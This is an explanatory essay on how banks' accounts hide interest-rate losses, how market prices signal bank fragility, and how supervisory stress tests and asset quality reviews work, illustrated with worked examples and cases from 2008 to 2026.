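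Expected-loss rules make losses visible earlier, but they depend on forecasts by the bank's own managers. A bank can also prevent a default by extending a loan that the borrower can't repay. In *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this "extend-and-pretend" lending, particularly at banks with higher solvency risks and lenient state supervisors.

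These standards cover only credit losses. If the 1.5 per cent bonds are government bonds, nobody expects a default, so a bank that classifies them as held to maturity still reports capital of 10.

### Reclassifying securities

A bank can sometimes move a bond it already owns from available for sale to held to maturity. It then records the bond at that day's market price, and later falls in the market price don't reduce the bank's equity. If the bank in the example had moved its bonds when they were worth 90, its accounts would show a loss of 4 instead of 9.5.

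In October 2008 the international standard setter let banks move some assets out of the categories they had to mark to market, and backdate the change to July. Deutsche Bank used the option to avoid €845 million of write-downs in the third quarter, and reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for that quarter.

American banks responded in a similar way to a change in capital rules. In 2014, regulators began requiring the largest banks to count gains and losses on available-for-sale securities in their capital. Fuster and Vickery (2018) studied these banks' holdings bond by bond and found that the banks moved securities into the held-to-maturity category, especially those most sensitive to interest rates. They found little clear evidence that the banks took less risk.

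João Granja (2023) found the same movement in 2021 and 2022. Banks were more likely to reclassify securities if they had less capital, more uninsured deposits or more exposure to interest rates. This pattern looks more like an attempt to protect reported capital than a plan to keep the bonds, because a bank whose depositors can leave at any moment can't easily promise to hold a bond for ten years. Some of the banks may still have meant to keep them.

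### Revaluing all American banks

Outsiders can estimate the losses missing from banks' accounts, because interest rates are public and American banks report roughly when their assets mature. *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) estimates these losses for the year to March 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 0.08 to 4.57 per cent.

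They took each bank's holdings from its regulatory filings for early 2022 and sorted them into maturity bands. They then reduced the value of each band by the fall in the price of Treasury bonds of the same maturity. Bonds with more than 20 years to run, for example, had lost about 30 per cent. In simplified notation, the loss is

$$\text{Loss} = \sum_b \big[m\,H_b + O_b\big]\,\Delta P_b,$$

where *H* is home mortgages and the securities made from them, *O* is other loans and securities, and ΔP is the proportional fall in Treasury prices for band *b*. Mortgages need the multiplier *m* because homeowners can repay early. It is the price change of a fund of mortgage securities divided by that of a Treasury index. If the fund fell by 12 per cent and the index by 10, *m* would be 1.2, and $50 million of mortgages in a band where Treasuries fell by 20 per cent would lose $12 million.

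Together, the banks' assets were worth about $2.2 trillion less than their book value, a shortfall equal to 96 per cent of the banks' total capital before rates rose. Assets had lost about 10 per cent of their value at the average bank and about 20 per cent at the worst-hit twentieth of banks. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) reported unrealized losses of only about $515 billion for the same quarter because its figure covers securities but not loans.

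The estimate therefore depends heavily on how Jiang and colleagues treated loans. They assumed that a loan loses as much value as a Treasury bond of the same maturity, with an adjustment for mortgages. They measured maturity by the date in the contract or the date when the rate next resets. Many borrowers repay early, which makes a loan less sensitive to interest rates, although fewer do so when refinancing would cost them more. When Jiang and colleagues instead used trading prices of individual mortgage pools, the loss was smaller but still above $1 trillion, and the ranking of banks by fragility did not change.

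Jiang and colleagues also left about a quarter of bank assets at book value, which makes their estimate of losses too low. They ignored hedges, which makes it too high, but probably not by much, since interest rate swaps covered only about 6 per cent of bank assets.

As a check, they used figures from 62 banks that choose to publish the duration of their assets, which is roughly the percentage of value the assets lose when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The average was 4.6, so a two-point rise implies a loss of 9.2 per cent, or $2.2 trillion on assets of $24 trillion. Drechsler and colleagues similarly calculated a loss of $1.75 trillion. Flannery and Sorescu got $1.1 trillion, using prices from a quarter earlier, shorter maturities for some loans and the banks' own fair values where available. The total is uncertain by a factor of about two, but even the lowest estimate is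 close to half of the banks' capital.

### The value of cheap deposits

All these estimates revalue a bank's assets but not its deposits. Drechsler, Savov and Schnabl argued in 2021 that deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because many depositors accept a low rate even when market rates are high. Running branches costs money, so low-rate deposits benefit the bank little when market rates are near zero and much more when they are high. On this view, long-term fixed-rate loans protect a bank, because their income is as stable as the interest it pays on deposits. Drechsler and colleagues found that banks do match their interest income closely to their interest costs, and that their profit margins hardly change with interest rates.

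Suppose the example bank's other loans have also lost 4.5, so that its capital at market prices is −4. Its 90 of deposits cost 1 percentage point less than borrowing in the market, including the cost of branches and staff. That saves 0.9 a year, which is worth 7.1 if the deposits stay for ten years. Adding this to the −4 makes the bank worth 3.1, so it is solvent.

But if half the depositors leave, the bank has to pay them in full, and the remaining deposits are worth only 3.6. The bank is then worth −0.4. In general, if *K* is capital at market prices, *V* the value of the deposits and *w* the share that leaves, the bank fails when

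$$K + (1-w)V < 0.$$

Here that happens once *w* exceeds 44 per cent. A depositor with more than the insured limit of $250,000 has no reason to withdraw if they expect the others to stay, but should withdraw first if they expect the others to leave. Jiang and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling solvency run. It can happen even if the bank can sell every asset immediately at the market price, because the bank loses the value of the deposits.

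The deposits are worth most when rates are high, which is also when the bank depends on them to stay solvent. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in a run in March 2023, had lost proportionally less on its assets than about 500 other banks, but uninsured deposits funded 78 per cent of its assets. Drechsler and colleagues published their own model of such runs that year with a broadly similar mechanism, so the two sides now disagree less than their first papers suggest. Both accept that the deposits have value while depositors stay. Nobody can reliably predict when depositors will leave, and Jiang and colleagues do not estimate the probability of a run at any bank. By early 2024, after the government had stepped in to support the banking system, only a few of the banks they considered at risk had failed.

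A supervisor who counted only the bonds would have closed many banks that survived, but counting the deposits at full value would have hidden the danger at others. It seems better to calculate a bank's value under several withdrawal rates than to add a single figure for deposits to its capital.

### The case against marking everything to market

A market price can fall below what an asset will eventually pay. Allen and Carletti (2008) modelled a crisis in which prices depend on how much cash buyers have. Suppose some institutions must sell ten bonds, each certain to pay 100 soon, and the only possible buyers have 700 in cash between them, so each bond sells for 70. Another bank holds the same bonds, owes 80 for each one and does not need to sell. It is insolvent at market prices, but under historical cost accounting it would stay open and could pay all its debts when the bonds pay out.

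Under capital rules, a low price can lead to further sales. If a bank must keep capital of at least 10 per cent of its assets and has exactly that, a loss of 1 on assets of 100 leaves it with assets of 99 and capital of 9. That capital supports assets of only 90, so the bank must sell assets worth 9. If many banks do this together and prices fall by another 0.5 per cent, the bank loses a further 0.45 and must sell about 4 more.

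Plantin, Sapra and Shin (2008) showed that managers may sell even before a rule forces them to. If they expect other banks to sell and the price to fall, marking to market gives them a reason to sell first, and their sales bring about the fall. This does the most damage when assets are long-lived, hard to sell and senior (first in line for repayment), as most bank loans are. Historical cost also causes bad sales, because a bank can report a gain in an asset's value only by selling it, so it sells the assets that have gained value and keeps the ones that have lost value.

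Prices are also poor indicators where few people trade. A handful of forced sales may set the price of a mortgage security, and the "fair value" of a loan that never trades comes from the bank's own model. In Kalman filter terms, the observation error is small for Treasury bonds and large for such loans, and it grows in a panic. As the error grows, a price should get less weight but should still count.

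### What happened in 2008

Laux and Leuz (2010) found little evidence that fair value accounting made the 2008 crisis worse, as many bankers had claimed. Loans were the largest group of assets at most banks and were not marked to market. Regulators also left most unrealized losses on available-for-sale debt out of capital, so those losses could not directly force a bank to sell. Banks did have to mark their trading assets to market, which mattered most at investment banks, but they could use models instead of distressed prices when markets became illiquid. Laux and Leuz thought banks were more likely to have overvalued their assets than to have written them down too far.

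Lenders can also force sales, regardless of how a bank accounts for its securities. If a bank has borrowed against a mortgage security and the security's price falls, the lender will ask for more collateral, even if the bank still carries the security at 100.

This evidence counts against the claim that the rules of 2008 caused the collapse. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if banks had to mark every loan to market and count every loss in capital, because no large banking system was doing that. The models of forced sales describe an effect that a stricter rule might have, and the protections that Laux and Leuz identified may explain why that effect was hard to find.

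### Disclosing losses without counting them

The usual compromise is to make banks publish market values but leave many of the losses out of regulatory capital. American banks report the market value of held-to-maturity securities in their regulatory filings, so anyone can subtract it from the book value to find the unrealized loss.

The FDIC adds up these differences every quarter. Unrealized losses on securities rose from $326.7 billion to $486 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, as the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.44 to 5.29 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026). The losses were the largest since the second quarter of 2024, though below the $684 billion of late 2023. Banks have become less exposed to such a rise in yields. Longer-term loans and securities made up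 33.0 per cent of their assets, down from 39.7 per cent at the end of 2022, according to the FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile*.

The September figure came out in late November, but analysts can easily correct for this kind of delay. Losses grew by $159 billion while the ten-year yield rose by 0.85 points, or about $19 billion for each tenth of a point. An analyst could apply that ratio to the latest yield to get a rough nowcast of losses the same day, as long as banks had not changed their holdings much.

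The FDIC's figure can fall even when banks have not recovered, because selling a bond at a loss moves the loss from the unrealized total into the bank's profits. Portfolio's *Csaknem 500 milliárd dolláros rejtett értékpapír-veszteségen ülnek az amerikai bankok* (2026) reports that banks took losses on such sales in the third quarter. The figure also omits some losses that banks recorded in equity before moving bonds to the held-to-maturity category, because the filings lack the detail needed to add such amounts, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025*.

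Disclosure helps investors and large depositors who read the filings, but it doesn't change the capital ratio, which usually determines when a supervisor must act. In March 2026 American regulators proposed counting more of the losses in regulatory capital. The proposal concerns accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI), the part of equity that contains unrealized gains and losses on available-for-sale securities. Covington's *Banking Agencies Propose Wide-Ranging Capital Reforms* (2026) explains that banks with more than $700 billion in assets must already include most AOCI in regulatory capital, while others could choose to leave it out.

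The new rule would extend the requirement to banks with between $100 billion and $700 billion in assets, phasing it in over five years and applying it fully by 2032, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). The change would reduce capital at 21 of these banks by a total of $49.5 billion, according to Risk.net's *AOCI reinclusion would strip $49.5bn from US bank capital*, though the amount changes with interest rates. *US regionals take $18bn AOCI hit in Q3* (Walker, 2026) reports that by the end of September AOCI losses at regional banks equalled 15 per cent of their CET1 capital, the highest-quality capital that regulators count. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

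Held-to-maturity securities would stay outside the calculation, which gives the affected banks the same reason to reclassify that Fuster and Vickery observed at the largest banks. At the end of 2025, these securities accounted for $207.4 billion of the $306.1 billion in unrealized losses reported in the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile*. Even if every bank had counted its available-for-sale losses in full, about two thirds of the total would have remained outside regulatory capital.

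## What market prices show before banks fail

The shares and debt of large banks trade every day, and investors do not have to value a bank's assets the way its accountants do. If they suspect losses that the bank has not deducted from its capital, such as those on bonds held to maturity, they pay less for its shares. Economists can estimate from these prices what the assets are worth and how likely the bank is to default.

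### From a share price to a probability of default

The usual method uses a model the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. Shareholders own the bank's capital but don't have to cover the shortfall if the bank is insolvent. Their shares therefore resemble a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. In effect, shareholders can buy the bank's assets by paying off its debts, and will do so only if the assets are worth more than the debts.

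Let *V* be the market value of the assets, *B* the debt due in *T* years, μ the expected growth rate of the assets and σ their volatility, meaning the standard deviation of their annual percentage change. The distance to default is

$$DD = \frac{\ln(V/B) + (\mu - \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}.$$

Distance to default (DD) is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's assets would have to fall short of their expected value before the bank owed more than it owned. If asset growth follows a bell curve, the probability of default is N(−DD), where N is the cumulative normal distribution.

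Suppose a bank has debts of 92 due in a year and assets of 100, which have an annual volatility (σ) of 4 per cent and no expected growth. The natural logarithm of 100/92 is 0.0834. Subtracting σ²/2, which is 0.0008, and dividing by 0.04 gives a distance to default of about 2.1.

| Value of assets | Distance to default | Probability of default | Market value of shares | Volatility of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
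| 100 | 2.1 | 2% | 8.0 | 49% |
| 95 | 0.8 | 22% | 3.4 | 88% |

An analyst can observe only the last two columns, and has to solve two equations to find *V* and σ:

$$E = V\,N(d_1) - Be^{-rT}N(d_2) \qquad\qquad \sigma_E\,E = \sigma\,V\,N(d_1)$$

*E* is the market value of the shares, σ_E is their volatility, and *r* is the risk-free interest rate, which is zero in the table. d₂ is the distance to default with *r* in place of μ, and d₁ is d₂ + σ√T.

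Because the bank has borrowed so much, a 5 per cent fall in its assets cuts the value of its shares by 57 per cent. That makes the share price a sensitive indicator. But the model assumes that all debts fall due on one date, whereas depositors can withdraw their money on any day.

### What a default swap implies

A credit default swap is insurance against a company's default. The buyer pays an annual fee, called the spread, and the seller compensates the buyer if the company defaults. For the seller to break even,

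$$\text{spread} \approx \text{annual default probability} \times \text{loss given default},$$

where the loss given default is the share of the debt that creditors fail to recover. If they would lose 60 per cent, a spread of 1.2 per cent implies a default probability of 2 per cent a year. If they would lose only 40 per cent, the same spread implies 3 per cent.

Sellers also want to be paid for taking the risk, because banks tend to default when investors are already losing money elsewhere. Sarin and Summers (2016) point out in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* that the true probability of default is therefore lower than the spread implies.

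### Warnings at European banks

Large European banks almost never declare bankruptcy, because a government or another bank usually steps in. In *Equity and Bond Market Signals as Leading Indicators of Bank Fragility*, Gropp, Vesala and Vulpes (2006) therefore tested whether market prices could predict serious weakness instead. They found that the distance to default gave warning 6 to 18 months ahead. Spreads on subordinated bonds, which a failing bank repays only after its other debts, gave warning only when trouble was close.

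Share prices respond to a bank's losses before bond prices do because shareholders gain or lose with every change in the value of the bank's assets. Bondholders can never receive more than the bank promised them, so a loss hardly matters to them until the assets are worth little more than the debts.

The working version of the study used monthly data from 1991 to early 2001, with share prices for 84 banks and bond prices for 59. It counted a bank as failing when the rating agency Fitch/IBCA cut its rating of the bank's own financial strength to C or below. Of the 32 banks downgraded, 11 received public support and 8 went through a major restructuring. The other 13 had neither, although the data for about half of them ended soon after the downgrade. Some of the apparently correct warnings may therefore have predicted poor profits rather than failure.

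High bond spreads also gave some false alarms. Some British banks had spreads that stayed above about one percentage point but were not downgraded during the study. Every bank outside the UK with spreads that high was downgraded, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### Before and after the crisis of 2008

Market prices gave little warning years ahead of the 2008 crisis. Sarin and Summers studied the six largest American banks and found that their credit default swap spreads averaged 0.32 per cent before the crisis. If creditors lose 60 per cent of what they are owed in a default, that spread implies a default probability of about 0.5 per cent a year. Option prices implied a 3.6 per cent chance that a bank's shares would be worth half their value a year later.

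Investors reacted sooner than regulators once losses began. Shares in large American financial firms had fallen sharply well before Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, but the bank's regulator considered it well capitalised until the collapse. Shortly before its bankruptcy that September, Lehman Brothers reported a Tier 1 ratio of 11.6 per cent, higher than the 8.4 per cent that the six largest banks had averaged before the crisis. The Tier 1 ratio is a regulatory measure of capital against risk-weighted assets.

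*Have Big Banks Gotten Safer* (Sarin and Summers, 2016) cites a comparison by Haldane and Madouros in which the market value of a bank's shares relative to its total assets explained failures about ten times as well as the Tier 1 ratio did. Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them hoping to buy them back for less, also noticed the growing risk. The accounting researcher Shiva Rajgopal told Global Trading that analysts, rating agencies and auditors had shown no such reaction (*Short interest can be a warning of bank collapse*, 2023).

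After the crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital, and the six banks' average Tier 1 ratio rose from 8.4 to 13.3 per cent. In theory, the volatility of a bank's shares is proportional to its assets divided by its capital, so it should have fallen from 24.7 to 15.6 per cent, but in 2015 it was 20.7 per cent. Default-swap spreads had tripled to 0.94 per cent, and the implied chance of shares losing half their value had risen to 4.6 per cent.

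Sarin and Summers concluded that the largest banks were not much safer than before, mainly because investors expected lower profits. The market value of the banks' shares had dropped from 14 to 10 per cent of their assets, so a smaller loss would wipe it out. Bulow (2016), in *Comments on Sarin and Summers (2016)*, contrasted this with the Federal Reserve's stress tests, in which the banks were unlikely to lose more than a few per cent of their assets.

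Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, offered two other explanations: investors had underestimated the risk before the crisis, and they now thought a government rescue less likely. Sarin and Summers doubted that the earlier optimism could explain the whole result, but their own figures support that explanation more than they allow, at least for volatility. From 1995 to 2005, the six banks' shares had an average volatility of 33.7 per cent and their Tier 1 ratio averaged 8.2 per cent. With that period as the baseline, the same formula predicts a volatility of 20.8 per cent, almost exactly the 2015 level.

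They had a better answer on government rescues. If investors no longer expected the government to protect creditors, default-swap spreads would rise, but the chance of a large fall in share prices would not necessarily rise. Preferred shares, which pay a set dividend before ordinary shareholders are paid, had also fallen in price, even though governments had already let their holders take losses during the crisis.

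### The failures of March 2023

Short seller William Martin began warning about Silicon Valley Bank on Twitter on 18 January 2023, seven weeks before it failed. He had found the problems in the bank's published earnings reports, according to *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter* (Lee, 2023).

Others were betting against banks too. Short positions in a fund of regional bank shares reached about 78 per cent of the fund's shares on 3 March, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Who saw it coming*. That was a warning about regional banks in general, most of which survived. At Silvergate, a smaller bank that closed the same month, short sellers and others had borrowed 82.4 per cent of the shares by 6 March. But S&P Global (2023) reports that across all American banks, borrowed shares were only 0.46 per cent of market value on 10 March, up from 0.29 per cent at the start of 2022.

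For the banks that mattered most, short selling gave a late signal. The fee for borrowing Silicon Valley Bank's shares rose only after the share price had halved, according to ProMarket. At First Republic, which failed in May, investors had borrowed hardly any shares at the start of March. By the end of the month, estimates of the proportion borrowed ranged from 7 to 37 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Short sellers play heroes and villains in the US bank crisis* (2023).

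Seay and Kimble (2025), in *Pricing Tail Risks*, found that before Silicon Valley Bank failed, shares had performed worse at banks with more uninsured deposits, and also at banks with higher leverage when their assets were valued at market prices. Share prices did not reflect the added danger of having both, although that combination makes a solvency run possible.

### How well accounts predict failure

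Market prices are useful to a supervisor only if they add information that a bank's accounts lack. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) tests how much the accounts reveal on their own. It uses balance sheets from about 37,000 American banks, covering 1863 to 1941 and 1959 to 2024. More than 5,000 of these banks failed.

In the modern period, the main warning signs of bank failure were low income relative to assets and heavy reliance on time deposits and wholesale funding, which cost more than ordinary deposits. The share of troubled loans typically rose by 10 percentage points in the five years before failure. The ratio of capital to assets fell by 8 percentage points over the decade before failure.

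Correia and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen failing bank a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. For failures within a year, the AUC was 86 per cent before deposit insurance and between 90 and 95 per cent afterwards. The models were usually nearly as accurate for years they had not been fitted to.

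A model can rank banks correctly even if they all hide losses in their accounts for years, as long as the weakest still look worse than the rest. Bad loans also reduce a bank's income eventually, whatever their value in the accounts. The study covered commercial banks, so it left out the thrifts, where book values were most misleading.

A high AUC doesn't prevent false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 banks will fail next year. A model with an AUC of about 93 per cent might catch 8 of them while also flagging a tenth of the 990 sound banks. Of its 107 warnings, 99 would be wrong. In the real data, banks in the worst 5 per cent on both warning signs had just over a one-in-four chance of failing within three years. That risk is high enough to justify an inspection, but closing all of these banks would include many that would have survived.

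The study also found that depositors and supervisors were slow to act on public information. If depositors had reacted at once, weak banks would have failed soon after the first bad figures, and nobody could have predicted their failure a year or more ahead. Before deposit insurance, deposits fell by an average of 13 per cent just before a bank failed, but failures with runs were as predictable as those without. Correia and colleagues concluded that most runs brought down banks that were already insolvent. Even if failure itself destroyed 20 per cent of a bank's value, an assumption they consider extreme, runs on solvent banks would explain at most 22 per cent of these failures.

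Prices add only a little to such accounting data. In the working version of the European study, using data from a year before the downgrade, adding the distance to default to accounting ratios raised a measure of the model's fit from 0.20 to 0.24. Traders mostly read the same accounts as everyone else, so a price is not an independent inspection of the loans. Its main advantage is speed, since traders can react to a rise in interest rates months before the next accounts come out. Share prices are unavailable for most small banks, whose shares aren't traded.

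### Why prices can understate the danger

An expected rescue lowers the spread on a bank's debt. If a bank has a 2 per cent chance of becoming insolvent in a year, creditors would lose 60 per cent and the government would rescue them three times out of four, the break-even spread is

$$0.02 \times 0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.3\%.$$

A bank with a 0.5 per cent chance of insolvency and no prospect of rescue would have the same spread. The spread reflects only the product of two probabilities as investors judge them, that the bank will become insolvent and that the government will not rescue it, just as a case count reflects the product of infections and the reporting rate. In the European data, bond spreads did not predict trouble at banks that were likely to receive public support, which made up about 80 per cent of the banks with suitable bonds. The distance to default still predicted trouble at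 these banks, because rescues usually protect creditors and not shareholders.

Quiet markets create a different error, because analysts estimate volatility from recent price changes and a calm year makes every bank look safer. In the first example, with the bank's assets and debts unchanged, reducing the estimate of σ from 4 to 3 per cent raises the distance to default from 2.1 to 2.8 and cuts the probability of default from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

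Merton's model also assumes that assets can gain value without limit. A bank's loans can't, because a borrower never repays more than the contract requires. Suppose a bank has lent 80 against a building worth 150. If the building loses a fifth of its value, it is worth 120 and the loan is still safe. The same percentage fall from 90 would leave the building worth 72, too little to cover the loan. The loan's value was steady in good times only because the building was worth far more than the loan.

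Nagel and Purnanandam (2020), in *Banks' Risk Dynamics and Distance to Default*, showed that a bank's asset volatility rises after bad news, and that a model with constant volatility can severely understate default risk in good times. In the example with assets of 95, doubling σ to 8 per cent raises the probability of default from 22 to 36 per cent. Corvino, Maglione and Palazzo (2026), in *Real time risk dynamics in the financial sector*, built on this work to estimate the default risk of American financial firms in real time.

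### Should supervisors act on prices?

Money and Banking's *How risky are the big US banks* (2016) argues for monitoring banks by market values, which are available at once and reflect expectations about the future. Sarin and Summers go further and want supervisors to make banks raise capital promptly when markets suggest a shortfall. In January 2008, by contrast, Lehman announced a 13 per cent dividend increase, and Citigroup did not cut its dividend until November. Sarin and Summers accept that markets misjudged the risk before the crisis, but think regulators' errors were larger and lasted longer.

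The main objection is that traders will anticipate what supervisors do. Suppose a supervisor helps any bank whose share price falls below 6, and a weak bank's shares are worth 4 without help and 8 with it. If traders expect help, they pay 8, which is above 6, so the supervisor does nothing and the shares are worth only 4. If traders expect no help, they pay 4, so the supervisor steps in and the shares are worth 8. Traders are wrong in both cases, so the rule gives no stable price. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

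Bond, Goldstein and Prescott found in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that market prices and a supervisor's own information complement each other. If inspectors already know that the bank's loans are bad, the supervisor can help it even with its shares at 8, and traders who expected help will have been right. A supervisor who had only the price could not tell this bank from a sound one whose shares are worth 8.

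A supervisor who acts on prices can also make them less informative by discouraging research. A trader who discovers hidden losses makes money by selling the shares before others find out. If the sale lowers the price enough that the supervisor steps in to help the bank, and that help raises the price again, the trader earns less or even loses money. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, showed that speculators may then trade less on what they know. The price would give the supervisor less information as a result.

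## How supervisors use stress tests

A bank's supervisors can demand details of its individual loans and use them in a stress test, while traders have to value the bank from what it publishes.

### From balance sheet to capital ratio

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how the American stress test works. The test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The largest banks take it every year, and the others generally take it every second year.

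The test starts from a bank's CET1 ratio, which is its highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Regulators weight each asset by its risk. A US government bond typically counts for none of its value, a sound home mortgage for half and a loan to a company for all of it, so $100 of each adds up to $150 of risk-weighted assets.

The Fed then writes a scenario that sets out the paths of 28 variables, including unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Banks with large trading businesses also face a sudden market shock, and some must assume that their largest trading partner defaults.

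Next, 21 models convert the scenario into income, losses and capital for each bank over nine quarters. For most types of loan, the loss in each quarter is

$$\text{loss} = \text{probability of default} \times \text{loss given default} \times \text{amount owed}.$$

Suppose a bank has lent $50 billion against office buildings. In an ordinary quarter, 0.2 per cent of the borrowers default and the bank loses 30 per cent of what they owe, or $30 million. In the stress scenario, 1 per cent default and the bank loses 45 per cent of what they owe because office prices have also fallen, which raises the loss to $225 million. The bank must also set money aside for the losses it expects over the following four quarters, so much of the total loss reduces its capital early in the recession.

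The models offset these losses with the bank's income, mainly interest and fees minus running costs. The models keep the bank's assets the same size, because otherwise a bank could pass by refusing to lend, which would make a real recession worse.

A bank that starts with capital of 12 on risk-weighted assets of 100, earns 4 and loses 7 finishes with

$$\frac{12 + 4 - 7}{100} = 9\%.$$

Suppose a bank's ratio of common equity tier 1 capital to risk-weighted assets falls from 12 per cent to a low of 9 per cent in the Fed's stress test. The bank passes because the regulatory minimum is 4.5 per cent. Since 2020 the size of the fall has also affected how much capital the bank must hold. The Fed adds the largest fall in the ratio to four quarters of planned dividends, measured as a share of risk-weighted assets. The bank's stress capital buffer is this total or 2.5 per cent, whichever is higher.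 If the bank plans dividends worth 0.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. It then needs a ratio of 8 per cent in ordinary times, before any surcharge for being very large. A bank that drops below its requirement faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

### When the starting figure is wrong

All these steps rely on the accounts the bank supplies. Suppose the bank has already lost 5 units of its capital on loans that will never be repaid but that it still carries at full value.

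| | As reported | With the hidden losses |
|---|---|---|
| Capital today | 12 | 7 |
| Income under stress | +4 | +4 |
| Losses under stress | −7 | −7 |
| Capital left | 9 | 4 |

The bank would finish with a capital ratio of 4 per cent, below the minimum, so it should not have passed, even if the scenario and the models were correct. Writing off the bad loans might also reduce risk-weighted assets to 95, but the ratio would rise only to 4.2 per cent.

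Supervisors look for hidden losses in a bank's assets with an asset quality review. Inspectors read loan files, revalue the buildings and other collateral behind the loans, and check whether borrowers can repay. This gives an estimate of what the assets are worth today, while the stress test estimates what would remain after a hypothetical shock.

The hidden losses can overlap with the losses that the models project. If 2 of the hidden 5 are on loans that the models already expect to default in the recession, the bank would finish with 6 per cent and pass. Supervisors therefore need to run the models again on the corrected loan data, because subtracting the hidden losses from the original result can count the same loss twice and make a bank look worse than it is.

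### The American test of 2009

By early 2009 investors no longer trusted the accounts of the largest American banks. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that the banks could not credibly explain their exposure to mortgages. In his account, investors therefore assumed the worst and share prices fell, which made it harder for the banks to raise capital. Barr worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a Federal Reserve governor.

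The Treasury and the Fed responded with the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, which tested 19 firms holding about two thirds of the assets in the American banking system. Supervisors specified a recession deeper than forecasters expected, in which house prices fell by a further 22 per cent in 2009 and unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent in 2010. The banks estimated their own losses, and supervisors then challenged the banks' data and assumptions.

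The results came out on 7 May 2009. The 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years, including 9.1 per cent of their loans, a higher loss rate than in the 1930s. Ten of them needed more capital. Based on their accounts at the end of 2008, they needed $185 billion, but they had since raised capital, agreed to sell businesses and earned more than expected, which reduced the amount to about $75 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion of that.

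The government had promised in advance to supply capital to any of these firms that could not raise it privately. The money would come from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which had already put just under $190 billion into all but one of the 19. Without that promise, announcing that Bank of America was short of $34 billion might have started a run. Supervisors could publish the shortfalls because creditors knew the government would cover any that remained. Nine of the ten firms raised the money privately within six months, and the Treasury supplied it to the tenth, the car lender GMAC.

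Bank shares recovered after the announcement, and the cost of insuring large banks' debt against default returned to where it had been before the worst of the crisis. These improvements can't all be attributed to the test, because the FDIC was also guaranteeing bank debt and the Fed was lending on a huge scale. There is no comparable group of banks that received the same support without a test.

### What investors learned

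Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) examined how much of the 2009 stress test results investors already knew. They compared each bank's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market, and found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Shares fell further at banks whose capital gap was larger than expected.

Later tests are harder to study this way because if one bank's shares rise by 3 per cent and another's fall by 3 per cent, the average change is zero, even though investors learned something about both. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) therefore measured the size of price movements regardless of direction. They found that prices moved more than usual and trading increased when the Fed published its results, and that the effects seemed stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt. They found no evidence that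 publication led analysts to do less research of their own.

Both studies provide good evidence that investors took the results seriously, but they can't establish that the results were correct, because investors will also trade on a false pass if they believe it.

### Banks that passed and then needed rescue

European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue programme, largely because of its banks. In March 2011, after outside consultants reviewed the banks' loan books, the Central Bank of Ireland announced that four banks needed €24 billion. It had set a higher capital target than the European test, which explains part of the difference, but the difference is too large for the target to explain all of it.

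The 2010 test also imposed losses on government bonds only if the banks held them for trading. Most of the bonds were in other accounting categories, where the test treated them as safe even though investors were already worried that Greece would default.

Stress tests can also miss funding risk, as they did with the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia. In the July 2011 test, its capital ratio fell to 10.4 per cent in the adverse scenario, about twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. By October the Belgian, French and Luxembourg governments were breaking it up. Dexia had funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing their loans. The test measured whether Dexia's capital could absorb losses but largely assumed that it could keep borrowing. An asset quality review would have found its Greek bonds, but only a separate test of its funding would have shown how quickly it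 could run out of cash.

These tests may have differed from the American one partly because Europe had no common fund in 2010 and 2011 that could put capital directly into banks, and several governments could barely afford to do it themselves. Finding a capital shortfall that nobody can cover makes a crisis worse, which gives supervisors a reason not to look too hard. American regulators had the same reason to leave insolvent thrifts open when the insurance fund was short of money. In Spain, by contrast, euro area governments made up to €100 billion available in June 2012, before a test that September found that Spanish banks needed about €59 billion. These few cases differ in other ways, but a promise of capital probably makes an honest test easier to run as well as to publish.

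### The euro area's review of 2014

The European Central Bank (ECB) was due to take over supervision of the largest euro area banks in November 2014 and wanted to know what condition they were in. It reviewed 130 of them, based on their accounts at the end of 2013, and used the findings in a stress test.

Countries had defined bad loans differently, so the ECB first imposed a common definition. A loan counted as non-performing if payments were more than 90 days late or the borrower was unlikely to repay without the bank seizing collateral. Inspectors read samples of loan files and applied their findings to similar loans. They increased the exposures counted as non-performing by €136 billion and lowered the value of the banks' assets by €47.5 billion.

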